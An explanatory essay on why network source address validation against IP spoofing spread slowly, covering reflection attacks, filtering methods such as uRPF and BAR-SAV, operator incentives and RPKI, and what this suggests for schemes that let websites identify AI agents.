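# Why network source validation spread so slowly and what that predicts for AI agent identification

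## How source addresses are forged, and what it means to identify an AI agent

In source address validation (SAV), a computer network checks whether the sender's address on each piece of data passing through it is plausible for the place the data came from, and discards the data if it is not. An internet standards document has recommended SAV since May 2000, because people who can forge the sender's address can flood a victim with traffic and stay hidden. Many networks still do not check. Korczyński and Nosyk (2023), in their encyclopedia entry *Source Address Validation*, judged deployment to be low more than two decades after the recommendation.

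AI agents are AI systems that visit websites, fill in forms or buy things on someone's behalf. They raise a related problem, because a website often cannot tell that an agent is visiting, or whose agent it is. Several proposals would have agents identify themselves, and the slow spread of SAV is evidence about how such proposals may fare.

### Packets, addresses and networks

Computers send data over the internet in packets, small blocks that travel separately. Each packet starts with a header that holds a destination address, where the packet should go, and a source address, where it came from. In the older of the two address formats now in use, an address is four numbers, such as 203.0.113.5. The sending machine fills in both addresses, and Korczyński and Nosyk point out that nothing at the packet level authenticates the source. Sending packets with a source address that belongs to someone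 else is called spoofing.

Spoofed packets still arrive, for much the same reason that a letter with a false return address gets delivered. According to the Internet Society's *Addressing the challenge of IP spoofing* (2015), a router, the machine that passes packets along, looks up only the destination address unless someone has configured it to do more.

A forger doesn't receive the reply, because it goes to the address in the source field. That rules out ordinary web browsing, which begins with a handshake in which each side has to answer the other. Some internet services, however, use a simpler protocol called UDP, in which the server answers a request without a handshake. According to *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, UDP does not validate source addresses.

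The internet consists of autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks under one routing policy, such as an internet provider, a university or a cloud company. Each has its own number and announces to the rest of the world which addresses can be reached through it, as APNIC's *BGP in review for 2025* (2026) describes. A routing report posted to a RIPE mailing list counted 79,972 autonomous systems on December 5, 2026. Of these, 68,728 only announced their own addresses and carried no traffic between other networks. No central office can check source addresses for everyone. Each network and its provider decide whether to validate them, so there are tens of thousands of separate decisions.

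### A reflection attack in numbers

The best-known use of spoofing is the reflection attack. Suppose an attacker controls a machine in a network that holds the addresses from 204.69.207.0 to 204.69.207.255, and wants to take a website at 203.0.113.5 offline. The attacker finds a DNS resolver (a server that looks up the addresses behind website names) that answers queries from anyone. The attacker's machine sends it a short query over UDP with 203.0.113.5 in the source field, so the resolver sends its answer to the website, which did not send the query.

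This helps the attacker because the reply can be far longer than the query. In *Deep Inside a DNS Amplification DDoS Attack* (2012), Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, gives a real 64-byte query that drew a 3,223-byte reply, about fifty times as long. At that ratio, 2 megabits per second of forged queries become 100 megabits per second of replies. Cloudflare (2026), in its report on attacks in the first half of the year, considers 100 megabits per second enough to overwhelm a server or website. An attacker who starts with 100 megabits per second can produce about 5 gigabits per second.

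Other services amplify much more. CISA lists a factor of 28 to 54 for DNS and 10,000 to 51,000 for memcached, a program that websites use to keep data in memory for quick access and that should not be open to the public internet. In February 2018 attackers used open memcached servers to flood GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's *February 28th DDoS Incident Report* (2018) gives the peak as 1.35 terabits and 126.9 million packets per second. The site went down for about five minutes and worked only intermittently for four more, until GitHub had moved its traffic behind a larger network.

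GitHub traced the flood to more than a thousand autonomous systems. But in a reflection attack, the packets that reach the victim come from the reflectors, so those systems were the ones hosting misconfigured memcached servers. The victim's records do not show which networks let the forged requests out. CAIDA's *Spoofer* project, which measures where spoofing is possible, says in its FAQ that nobody can determine which network an arbitrary spoofed packet came from. This makes it hard to blame or bill the network responsible.

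Reflection attacks are now a minority of attacks but still numerous. In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare (2026) stopped 18.2 million attacks that flood a network with packets. DNS amplification made up 3.43% of them, or more than 600,000, after a 215% surge. Over the same quarter, reflection through another protocol, CLDAP, fell by 99.5%. Attackers change reflectors easily, which is one reason to stop forged packets where they start.

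### Hiding, impersonating and framing

An attacker can also use spoofing to send a server a stream of requests to open connections, each with a different made-up source address, so that the server ties up its resources waiting for replies that never come. Spoofing also lets an attacker pose as a machine inside the target's own network. Korczyński and Nosyk describe a case in which a single forged packet of this kind changes the records that determine where a domain name leads, allowing the attacker to hijack the name.

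The use of forged addresses most relevant to identity is framing someone else. In April 2019 someone forged the addresses of large US banks, including Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and SunTrust, in a surge of traffic that made the banks appear to be scanning the internet for open machines, as intruders do before an attack. In CyberScoop's *Someone is spoofing big bank IP addresses*, Andrew Morris, founder of the traffic-monitoring company GreyNoise, noted that the volume was too low for a flooding attack. He suggested that the aim was to get firewalls and other security products to block the banks, embarrassing the companies that sell those products. The banks then had to ask each vendor to lift its block.

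Akamai's *Financial Services Attack Economy* (2019) describes what looks like the same campaign, which it says began in March. Machines that received the forged connection requests marked the banks' addresses as malicious, and angry security teams called Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes blocklists, to ask why they were listed. Akamai found it plausible that the attackers wanted to embarrass the vendors, but had "no direct evidence of intent".

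The trick still worked five years later, in October 2024, when someone forged the addresses of relays in Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, so that hosting companies would receive automatic complaints about port scans. According to *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the Tor Project's account, a few relays went offline for a time before investigators found the source of the packets and had it shut down. If people treat an easily forged address as evidence, its owner is worse off than if they had no evidence at all.

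### What BCP 38 asks for

The recommendation of May 2000 is *Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000), which network engineers call BCP 38 (Best Current Practice 38). It anticipated the framing problem, warning that an administrator who blocks the apparent source of an attack may cut off innocent people and so unwittingly help the attacker.

Ferguson and Senie urged every provider of internet connectivity to filter packets by source address, and asked administrators to log the packets they drop. For the network above, with addresses from 204.69.207.0 to 204.69.207.255, the router that connects it to its provider should forward packets whose source address lies in that range and drop all others. Under this rule, the first router drops the forged query in the reflection attack because its source field contains 203.0.113.5.

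Ferguson and Senie wrote of "ingress" filtering because the packets are entering the provider's network. Later writers call the same check outbound SAV because the packets are leaving the customer's network. It mostly protects other networks. Inbound SAV is a separate check on packets that arrive from outside, and it protects the network that performs it.

Ferguson and Senie say in BCP 38 that filtering does nothing against floods from genuine addresses, and that a customer can still forge a neighbour's address within the permitted range. The filter does guarantee that an attack comes from the block of addresses it appears to come from, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. But no single network can solve the problem alone because, as CAIDA observes, one unfiltered entry point is enough to send spoofed traffic to the entire internet.

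### What a website knows about its visitors

For a website, a visitor's address is normally genuine because web traffic begins with a handshake. Cloudflare's documentation treats addresses as impossible to spoof at this level. But a genuine address may reveal very little about the visitor. An agent running on its user's laptop, for example, connects from the same home address as the user.

Each request also carries a User-Agent string, a line of text naming the software that sent it. The sender writes this string, just as it writes the source address, and can falsify it. Even a true string may not distinguish an agent from a person. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that many browsing agents work through a browser built on the same base as Google's Chrome, and so send the same sort of string as millions of people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents,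 found only seven that published stable strings and address ranges for sites to check against. Six used Chrome-like strings together with home or local addresses. Most did not disclose by default that they were AI.

Sites can look for other clues. Wang and colleagues built a test website where seven agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, with 1,000 trials for each agent, and then had 56 students do the same tasks. A classifier trained on the results detected all seven agents, largely from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some pasted whole passages at once, or moved the pointer to a button without crossing the space between. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected one of the seven. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) also found that combined technical clues separated all six agents tested from people, although some agents got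 past every anti-bot tool in the study.

So a site that tries hard enough can detect an agent. But Wang and colleagues concede that later agents may behave more like people, and the quirks they found seem like ones a developer could remove. Jerky mouse movements also don't show whom the agent is acting for.

### Identification, attribution and provenance

When an AI agent books a hotel room, for example, the question "Who is acting?" can mean several things, and proposals for identifying agents differ in which meaning they address.

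*Identification* lets a receiver verify which agent, or which agent operator (the company or person that runs it), sent a request. For example, the hotel's site could confirm that the booking came from OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and not from an imitation. ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically for this purpose, and it is the only agent in the Index that does.

*Attribution* ties an action to a person or organisation that can be held responsible. If the booking turns out to be fraudulent, the hotel wants to know who must pay. A valid signature leads to OpenAI, which may or may not be the party at fault, and the name of the customer who gave the instruction appears nowhere in it. (Security researchers often use the word more loosely. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) it means working out which agent system made a visit.)

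*Provenance* is a checkable record of where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it. If a picture of the hotel's pool later turns up in a review, a record attached to the image could show that AI generated it. The reader still wouldn't know who posted the picture, or whether an agent did.

SAV identifies the sender only roughly, because a validated address points to a network rather than a person. It helps with attribution only if the network's operator can and will look up the customer. It has no bearing on provenance.

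### Why compare the two, and where the comparison may fail

SAV and agent identification both place a burden on senders so that other people can know who is acting. A network operator takes on extra work and risks dropping a customer's legitimate packets, while an agent operator can lose access to sites. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular sites, changing only the User-Agent string. When the string read ChatGPT-User instead of naming an ordinary browser, 21% of sites refused the request and another 5% served a different page. Only 5.7% refused when the string named an unknown bot. On these figures, an operator loses more access by declaring an AI agent than by using the name of an unknown bot.

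The same experiment is a reason to be cautious about the parallel. Chen and colleagues fetched a sample of pages through Anthropic's real fetcher, which connects from an address range that Anthropic publishes. It retrieved 77% of the pages that had blocked their imitation of it. An agent that can prove its identity may therefore get better access to the sites it visits. A network that filters its outgoing packets gets no similar benefit, because the operators of the receiving networks cannot tell that it filters.

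Websites can also turn visitors away, and if enough of them refused unidentified agents, identification might spread far faster than SAV did. To do this, sites would have to tell undeclared agents from people, which most now do badly, and a site that mistakes a person for an agent loses a customer.

Address spoofing and undisclosed agent use also differ morally. A spoofed packet contains a false source address. CAIDA finds very few legitimate reasons for sending one, and hardly anyone defends a right to do so. An agent working through its user's own copy of Chrome may send the site nothing false, because the browser is Chrome and the address belongs to the user. People disagree about whether the agent owes the site any further disclosure.

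## How networks filter forged addresses, and what filtering costs them

A router validates source addresses by checking each packet against the set of addresses that are legitimate for the connection it arrived on, and dropping the packet if its address isn't in the set. The methods differ mainly in where that set comes from. If the set is too large, forged packets get through, and if it is too small, the router drops packets from paying customers. Sriram, Montgomery and Haas (2020) report in *Enhanced Feasible-Path Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding* that internet providers often fear dropping their customers' legitimate packets, even with the more forgiving of the older methods.

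### Lists kept by hand

The filter BCP 38 proposed is an access list of the customer's address ranges, which provider staff enter into the router by hand. In *Ingress Filtering for Multihomed Networks*, a follow-up to BCP 38, Baker and Savola (2004) consider access lists the most bulletproof method if people maintain them properly.

The drawback is that somebody has to update the list whenever a customer starts using a new range, and until they do, the router discards packets from the new addresses. If the provider buys connectivity from a larger provider that also filters, the change has to reach that network too. Baker and Savola conceded that maintaining lists by hand may be too burdensome for networks with hundreds or thousands of ranges.

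### Checks against the routing table

Routers already hold most of the information such a list needs. Networks announce their addresses through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and each router turns these announcements into a table of where to send packets. In a reverse-path check, the router looks up a packet's source address in that table as if it were a destination. The table changes whenever the routes do, so nobody has to type in a list. Baker and Savola describe several versions of this check.

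In strict mode, a router accepts a packet only if the router's best route to the source address goes back over the connection the packet arrived on. Baker and Savola call this method simple, cheap and fast. It works where traffic takes the same path in both directions, which is common between a customer and its provider but not between large providers.

In feasible mode, the router also checks routes it has received but isn't using. If a customer announces the same address range over two lines, its packets can pass on either one.

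In loose mode, the router accepts a packet if it has any route to the source address, wherever that route leads. It drops only packets from addresses it could not reply to, such as unassigned ones. Many smaller networks have a default route, which the router uses for destinations missing from its table. Some routers count this as a route to every address, in which case loose mode blocks nothing. One variant of loose mode ignores default routes for this reason. Baker and Savola advise against using loose mode between a provider and its customer.

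### A customer with two providers

Suppose a company holds the ranges 192.0.2.0/24 and 198.51.100.0/24, each a block of 256 addresses that share their first three numbers. It buys connectivity from two providers, X and Y, which also exchange traffic directly with each other. The company announces the first range only to X and the second only to Y. This lets it divide its incoming traffic between the two lines, because packets for each range arrive through the provider that received the announcement. Outgoing packets need not follow the same division. The company's router may choose a provider by destination, so a packet from 198.51.100.7 can legitimately leave through X.

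In strict mode, X drops this packet. X has learned a route to 198.51.100.0/24 only from Y, so its best route to 198.51.100.7 leads to Y, but the packet came directly from the company. Feasible mode also drops it, because the company never announced that range to X and X has no second route to it. With an access list, the packet passes only if someone at X has added the second range to the list.

Loose mode lets the packet through because X has a route to 198.51.100.7. It blocks only packets whose source address X has no route to, and X also has a route to 203.0.113.5, the website under attack in the earlier example. If an intruder controls a machine inside the company and sends DNS queries with that source address, loose mode lets those through too.

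The company could announce both ranges to both providers and mark one line for each range as a backup. Feasible mode then works on the company's own lines, but networks further along can still drop its packets. Suppose Y prefers the shorter route to 192.0.2.0/24 through X to the backup route over the company's line. Y then has no reason to announce the backup route to X. If X also filters packets arriving from Y, it drops those with source addresses in that range.

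### The enhanced check

Sriram and colleagues addressed cases like this in a 2020 best current practice published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Their method uses the fact that a BGP announcement names the autonomous system where an address range originates. X can therefore match both ranges to the same company, even though it received their announcements from different neighbours.

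The first of its two procedures, Algorithm A, has three steps:

1. The provider lists every network whose ranges it has heard about from its customers.
2. For each of these networks, it collects all the ranges that originate there, including ones it heard about from other neighbours.
3. It accepts all of a network's ranges on every customer connection where it has heard at least one of them.

X has received a route to 192.0.2.0/24 from the company and a route to 198.51.100.0/24 from Y, so it accepts packets from the company with source addresses in either block. It still drops the query with the forged address 203.0.113.5.

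Algorithm A fails if the provider receives none of a network's announcements over the connection that carries the network's packets. Suppose X and Y are both customers of a larger provider, Z. The company now announces both ranges to both X and Y, but marks its announcements to X with a standard BGP tag so that X does not pass them on. Z then receives the company's announcements only through Y, so Algorithm A drops any of the company's packets that reach Z through X.

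Algorithm B avoids this by having Z use one list for all its customers. The list contains every range that any customer has announced to Z, plus any others that originate in the same networks. The company's packets now pass, but one customer of Z can forge the addresses of another.

Sriram and colleagues recommend strict mode for a directly connected customer network that has one provider and no customers of its own, Algorithm B for more complicated customers, and loose mode on connections to other providers. The enhanced check needs routers that can compare packets with a separate list instead of the ordinary routing table, and memory to store that list. The list seems to need little memory. They estimate that it would hold about 1,100 address ranges for a regional provider and 32,000 for a very large global one, which is 1 or 2% of the routes they expect such providers' routers to hold.

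### BAR-SAV

Both algorithms depend on BGP announcements, so they can miss addresses that a network uses but does not announce. A newer method, BAR-SAV, also uses signed records. Sriram, Lubashev and Montgomery (2026) describe it in *Source Address Validation Using BGP UPDATEs, ASPA, and ROA (BAR-SAV)*, an IETF draft of July 2026 that is not yet a standard.

BAR-SAV uses two kinds of record. The holder of an address range uses a Route Origin Authorization (ROA) to name a network that may announce that range. A network uses an Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) to list its providers. Use of ROAs is growing, while the ASPA specification is still a draft.

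To build the list for one customer, the router starts with the customer's network. It adds every network that names the customer as a provider in an ASPA record, or that appears in BGP announcements as the customer's own customer. It repeats the search for each network it adds until it finds no more. It then accepts every address range that any of these networks announces, over any connection, or that a ROA allows any of them to announce.

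Under this procedure, X would accept the company's packets even if the company had announced nothing to X, because the search starts from the company itself. Z would accept them if the company named X as a provider in an ASPA record.

BAR-SAV can also accommodate content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their users and may receive a request at one location but answer it from another. The answer carries the first location's source address, which the network at the second location does not announce, so the older reverse-path checks drop it. BAR-SAV accepts the answer if the address holder has published a ROA that names the network at the second location.

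The table shows how provider X would treat the two packets in the example, assuming that 203.0.113.5 belongs to a network outside X's customer base.

| Method | Legitimate packet from 198.51.100.7 | Forged packet from 203.0.113.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | Passes if someone has listed the range | Dropped |
| Strict mode | Dropped | Dropped |
| Feasible mode | Dropped | Dropped |
| Loose mode | Passes | Passes |
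| Enhanced check (A or B) | Passes | Dropped |
| BAR-SAV | Passes | Dropped |

BAR-SAV saves operators from maintaining access lists by hand, because the router builds the filter automatically. In the draft, Sriram and colleagues attribute the low adoption of manual lists to operating costs, human error and the need to coordinate changes with several other networks. But BAR-SAV works best when other networks publish accurate records, and the filtering network can't control whether they do. If the router can't obtain the records, the draft recommends falling back to loose mode, so that a failure lets in forged packets instead of cutting off customers.

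### How the methods performed in simulation

In *EZ-SAVE*, Scaglione, Furuness and colleagues (2026) published the first simulation study to compare these methods. They modelled the internet as a graph of autonomous systems, using CAIDA's October 2025 data on which networks buy connectivity from which. In 1,000 trials with five destinations, they picked a legitimate sender and a forger at random from networks at the edge of the internet that have more than one provider. They varied the share of filtering networks from 0 to 99% and measured how many forged packets each method caught and how many legitimate ones it dropped.

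The results depended heavily on how networks announced their addresses. When every network announced all its ranges to all its providers, only strict mode dropped legitimate packets. When networks announced some ranges to only some providers, as the company does with X and Y, both strict and feasible mode dropped legitimate packets. BAR-SAV and Algorithm A still dropped none, and they caught forged packets at a rate comparable to strict mode's.

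The hardest case was a network that announces nothing to one of its providers, or tells that provider not to pass its announcements on. Without ASPA records, every method dropped a significant share of such a network's legitimate packets. Once the sender had published an ASPA record, BAR-SAV dropped no legitimate packets and still caught most forgeries.

Scaglione and colleagues found the hardest case in 2.3% of edge networks with several providers, using public routing data. Such data miss most cases because the withheld announcements rarely reach the machines that collect them. The researchers also surveyed network operators, and 40% of respondents said they used the practice. Another 30% announced only some ranges to some providers, and 17% did nothing of the kind to steer their traffic. The survey had only 31 responses. Herzberg (2025) had appealed for more in *(Large) Internet Security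 Lecture, and reminder re Source Address Validation (SAV) Deployment* when there were 11, one of them from an edge network. The true figure could be far from 40%, but the hardest case is probably much more common than 2.3%.

The simulations also make BAR-SAV look somewhat better than it is, because their main results assume that only networks at the edge steer traffic in these ways. Herzberg, Scaglione and colleagues, in *Simulations of RPF SAV Methods (uRPF and BAR-SAV)*, also simulated a case where half of the networks in the middle withheld announcements from one provider. BAR-SAV then dropped some legitimate packets even though the sender had published an ASPA record. Kotikalapudi Sriram co-wrote both this study and the BAR-SAV draft, which gives zero false positives as the method's main advantage, but that holds only under favourable conditions.

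Filtering is therefore technically hard for some networks, and a careful operator has reason to hesitate before turning on strict mode for a customer with two providers.

### Networks with a single provider

Filtering causes trouble only when a network has more than one path to the rest of the internet. If this trouble were the main reason networks don't filter, almost no spoofed packets would escape from networks with only one provider.

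In *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) analysed which networks could safely use feasible mode. As of August 2019, 84.3% of autonomous systems were stubs, which carried no traffic for other networks, and 38.2% of all autonomous systems were stubs with a single provider. The provider of such a stub can turn on feasible mode without dropping legitimate packets, as long as the stub announces all its addresses. The stub has a strong incentive to do this, because nobody can reach addresses it doesn't announce. Baker and Savola wrote in 2004 that filtering between a provider and a network of this kind "should always be done".

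Luckie and colleagues had test results for 438 of these single-provider stubs from the year to August 2019. Volunteers had tried to send spoofed packets from inside them, and some packets got out of 21.5% of the networks, or about 94. Single-provider stubs are easy to filter, but they did only slightly better than the other networks tested, about 26% of which let spoofed packets out (inferred from the 25.2% figure for all networks tested).

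This is strong evidence against technical difficulty as the main explanation, though difficulty may still matter. Networks with several providers tend to be larger and may have more skilled staff, which would help them filter despite the harder task. Luckie and colleagues point out that more complex networks also tend to have more money, and that Comcast and AT&T, two of the largest and most complex, filter throughout their networks. Comparing networks with equal resources might therefore show a larger gap. Even so, more than a fifth of the easy cases failed, and problems with multiple providers can't explain those failures.

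Luckie and colleagues report that some providers hesitate to filter a customer who has no other provider, because the customer could later add one. If the customer does, and starts dividing its announcements between the two, a check that worked for years begins to drop the customer's packets, and the first provider may hear of the change only when the customer complains. This is a problem of keeping track of customers, and a provider could deal with it by asking them to give notice.

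### What network operators say

Network operators have discussed their reasons for years on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. People who post there are not a representative sample, but they are often frank.

In March 2012 a doctoral student, Bingyang Liu, suggested to the mailing list that stub networks don't filter because they leave it to their providers, and that the largest networks don't because they face false positives and unmanageable filter lists. Patrick Gilmore (2012), in *BCP38 Deployment*, answered that these reasons were "somewhat valid" but not the main ones. He put money first. A network may have to buy equipment that supports the check, and it has to pay people to run it either way. It also loses revenue if customers dislike the filter or are affected by a mistake, because they "will find someone who doesn't filter and move". His second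 reason was laziness, or inertia, which he said was not a joke.

An earlier message supports the view that the cost of filtering depends largely on the equipment. Jason Lumenello of the carrier XO wrote in March 2004 that XO had validated source addresses on its customer-facing routers for some time "with no ill effects". The remaining decision was whether to add loose mode in the core of the network, which depended on how well a given router could perform the check. Roland Dobbins (2014), in *BCP38*, told the list that many networks already filtered, including very large ones, using different mechanisms in different places.

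In October 2020 Brian Knight explained that strict mode would drop legitimate packets arriving from his network's several providers, while loose mode would never block an outside packet claiming to come from his own network, because his routers had routes to those addresses. Jared Mauch replied in *Ingress filtering on transits, peers, and IX ports* (2020) that loose mode would still drop a surprising amount of "garbage". Knight's objection is correct, but it concerns inbound SAV and gives no reason to leave a network's own customers unfiltered.

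More systematic evidence supports Gilmore. Korczyński and Nosyk list the fear of dropping legitimate packets, the limits of equipment and the lack of a direct economic benefit as obstacles to filtering. Luckie and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 84 network operators that found many lack the time and knowledge to keep filters accurate. Scaglione and colleagues mention another survey, in which vendors and network operators wanted clearer guidelines and better data on how well the methods work before adopting them. Most of these are ordinary difficulties of running a network, and none is large, but they are enough to stop an operator who gains little by filtering.

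### Equipment defaults

In the same 2012 discussion, Leo Bicknell argued that it was a mistake to expect internet providers to configure filtering, and that "nothing will happen" as long as people kept pressing consumer providers to do it. In Bicknell's view, their customers used too many kinds of home equipment, and one faulty product could ruin the plan for a whole network. Bicknell wanted manufacturers to ship home routers with the reverse-path check switched on, and the same default in DOCSIS, the standard for internet service over cable television lines.

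Luckie and colleagues often found cable customers who could send packets only from the single address their provider had assigned, mainly because of facilities built into DOCSIS, the cable internet standard. The provider's equipment keeps track of which address belongs to which customer, so it can check each packet without consulting BGP. This also stops a customer from forging a neighbour's address, which a check on the whole network would miss. Similar features exist for other kinds of access network, but the IETF's *Intra-domain SAVNET Problem Statement* (2026) notes that not every network uses them.

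Home routers also stop some spoofing by accident. With the older address format, a household's devices usually share one public address. The router writes that address into each outgoing packet as the source, which normally overwrites a forged one. Luckie and colleagues tested addresses between September 2018 and August 2019, and spoofed packets got out from 6.2% of those behind such routers, compared with 13.8% of those without one. The newer format has enough addresses that devices rarely need to share, so networks lose this protection as they move to it and have to filter deliberately.

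Most other network equipment has filtering off by default, so an operator who has filtered for years can lose the protection by installing a new router and forgetting to turn filtering on. The operator may not notice, because spoofed packets cause no trouble on the network that lets them out. Users of the testing software told Luckie and colleagues that they had believed their networks were fully filtered but hadn't checked every part. Some discovered gaps that had appeared after an upgrade.

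Luckie and colleagues saw the same thing at technical meetings for network operators, where several of the temporary wireless networks that the organisers set up let spoofed packets out. The organisers often fixed the problem during the meeting after a private message, but the next temporary network, a few months later, had the same gap.

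## Who pays and who gains when a network filters

Whether a network filters depends on how the cost of filtering compares with what the network gets in return.

### When filtering pays

Suppose that filtering its outgoing packets would bring a network a gain of *g* a year and spare it a penalty of *p*, such as a fine or a lost contract. Running the filter costs *c*, and with probability *q* the filter drops customers' traffic by mistake, which costs the network *L*. A network that considers only its own accounts filters if

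*g* + *p* > *c* + *qL*

This condition leaves out the benefit to other people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider would gain $1,000 a year from filtering and faces no penalty for not doing it. Filtering would take $5,000 in staff time and carry a 2% risk of losing customers worth $200,000, for a total expected cost of $9,000. The provider therefore doesn't filter, even if filtering would spare victims elsewhere $100,000 in damage.

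An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in these terms and calls it "actually remarkable" that a sizeable share of networks filter anyway. Part of the explanation may be that some networks, such as cable providers, have almost no costs to outweigh the small gain.

The penalty for not filtering is also usually close to zero, because outsiders can't easily see which networks filter. In APNIC's *Why is Source Address Validation still a problem?* (2023), Qasim Lone, the first author of the 2020 study, points out that neither the public nor other networks have ready access to this information. Networks that had it might use it to decide whom to exchange traffic with. For now, whether a network filters doesn't affect its reputation.

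### One open network is enough

If each of 1,000 networks independently has a 99% chance of filtering, the chance that all of them filter is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten networks remain open. For an even chance that all of them filter, each would need a 99.93% chance of filtering. The real internet has about 80,000 networks, so 99% compliance would leave about 800 open.

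Many network operators buy the same equipment with the same defaults, so their decisions aren't independent. That makes full compliance somewhat more likely than the calculation suggests, but it doesn't change the average number of open networks. An attacker who can rent a server needs only one open network, and Lone and colleagues see "no path towards overcoming the weakest-link problem".

Partial filtering still helps, because it reduces the number of places from which attackers can forge source addresses. An attacker who controls 10,000 hijacked home devices can't choose where they are, and if nine-tenths of them sit behind filters, only 1,000 can forge an address. An attacker who rents servers has more choice but has to find a host that doesn't filter, and the fewer such hosts there are, the easier it is for other networks to watch them or cut them off. However, the benefit from each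 additional network that filters is small and spread over the whole internet, so no individual victim has much reason to pay for it.

### What distinguishes the providers with larger gaps

Lone and colleagues tried to find out which costs and incentives matter in practice. They studied 334 internet service providers that together hold most of the broadband market in about 60 countries. For April to September 2019, they combined volunteers' tests with weekly scans for faulty home routers that forward DNS queries to an outside server without replacing the original sender's address. If the outside server answers, the network has failed to filter a packet with a foreign source address.

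They found evidence of missing SAV at 250 of the 334 providers, or 75%. (The paper gives 73%, which matches a total of 343 given in one passage, but its own breakdown adds up to 334.) Partial filtering was common, since at 149 of the 250, other tests showed filtering elsewhere in the provider's network. Only 33 providers had results that all showed filtering, and 51 had no results.

The researchers then ran a regression on the 250 providers with gaps, using as the outcome the natural logarithm of the share of a provider's addresses in blocks where at least one test had got a forged packet out. They counted blocks of 256 addresses or fewer, so the shares are low estimates. The median share was 0.12% and the maximum was 52%. The model explained about 47% of the variation between providers.

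| Factor | Coefficient | Associated difference in the spoofable share |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has signed at least one of its routes | −0.313 | About 27% smaller |
| 1% more machines usable as amplifiers | 0.368 | About 0.37% larger |
| One more point on a ten-point UN index of telecommunications development | −0.164 | About 15% smaller |
| Infected machines sending spam (two measures) | 0.099 and −0.068 | Not significant |
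| Average subscription price | 0.001 | Not significant |
| Revenue | 0.00001 | Not significant |

The outcome is a logarithm, so a coefficient of −0.313 multiplies the share by *e* to the power of −0.313, or 0.73, a reduction of 27%. Lone and colleagues read the coefficient directly as a 31.3% reduction. The estimate is also imprecise, since its standard error gives a 95% range of about 1% to 46% for the reduction. The effect was no longer significant in the smaller sample of 182 providers with price and revenue data.

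The result on amplifiers may be partly an artefact of how the gaps were found. Lone and colleagues treat badly secured amplifiers, which include open DNS resolvers, as a sign that a provider neglects security, but they also found most of the gaps through faulty resolvers. Missing SAV is therefore easier to detect at a provider whose customers own many misconfigured devices, even if that provider filters no less than others.

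The price and revenue data come from that smaller sample, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Still, the adoption condition would lead us to expect no effect, since a rich provider can afford to filter but gains no more from it than a poor one does.

The findings on size are harder to interpret. According to the paper's abstract, larger providers do worse, but a later passage reports higher rates of unfiltered space among smaller providers. In the regression, the effect of having more subscribers depends on how many addresses the provider announces. More subscribers are associated with a smaller spoofable share among providers with fewer than about 450,000 addresses, and with a larger share among providers with more. (The printed coefficients put the turning point nearer 640,000.) About three-quarters of the providers have more than 450,000 addresses. For the provider with the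 most addresses, a 1% increase in subscribers is associated with a 0.5% increase in the spoofable share.

By contrast, for a provider with the median number of subscribers, the coefficients imply that 1% more addresses go with a spoofable share about 0.9% smaller. Part of this is arithmetic, because the number of addresses is also the denominator of the share. Larger providers therefore do worse in most of the sample if size is measured by subscribers, but not if it is measured by addresses. For about 96% of providers, announcing more separate address ranges went with a larger spoofable share, which is better evidence that complexity matters.

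All of this concerns the size of the gaps at providers that have them. Lone and colleagues did not study why some providers filter everywhere, which is closer to what the adoption condition explains.

### Why signing routes spread faster

Network operators have adopted another security measure, the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), much faster. The IETF standardised RPKI in 2012, and address holders use it to publish signed records called ROAs. *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) reports that ROAs covered 12% of announced IPv4 address ranges in January 2019 and 52% in August 2024. By December 5, 2026, a report on RIPE's *routing-wg* mailing list counted valid records for 774,585 of 1,089,146 ranges, or 71%. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found 52,661 networks named in ROAs at the end of 2025, equal to about two-thirds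 of the networks now on the internet.

These percentages aren't directly comparable with SAV figures, because an operator can sign one range at a time, whereas a single unfiltered router can let forged packets out. But signing went from rare to normal in under eight years, while SAV deployment was still low after 23 years.

The main difference is that signing protects the signer. Suppose another network announces the company's range 192.0.2.0/24 as its own, by mistake or to steal traffic. If the company has published a signed ROA, any network that checks the records can recognise the announcement as false and reject it. Testart and colleagues report that almost all of the largest transit networks, which carry traffic between other networks, now reject such announcements. So the company gets much of the protection as soon as it signs, even if nobody else does.

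Signing also disrupts a network less than SAV does, because the holder publishes a record and doesn't change its routers. It still carries some risk, and Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* mentions a mistake in a North Korean record that caused a national outage. But for most holders, signing brings a larger gain than SAV and a smaller expected loss.

RPKI offers a further test because it also requires networks to filter out false routes. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) put signing at 60.3% of routes worldwide in February 2026, but found that only 26.6% of its measurement points were on networks that reject invalid routes. Sheryl Hermoso writes in the report that operators sign first because the risk is low and the benefits are clear, and put off rejecting routes because they fear dropping legitimate traffic. Operators raise the same objection to SAV. Rejecting routes brings a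 smaller gain and a greater risk than signing, so the comparison can't show which difference matters more. Outbound SAV offers a network even less than rejecting false routes, which at least keeps its own users' traffic from being misdirected.

Signing brought a network little private gain until the large transit networks began rejecting invalid routes. A fairly small number of companies thus gave tens of thousands of others a reason to sign.

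It is also easier to sign on another network's behalf than to filter for it. Between April and July 2026, China's national internet registry published records for the country's main providers, and coverage there rose from 4% to 81%, according to Kentik. A single record for China Mobile grew from 69 entries to 19,975. No registry could turn on SAV for other networks, because the filters run on each network's own routers.

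### Does filtering pay for itself?

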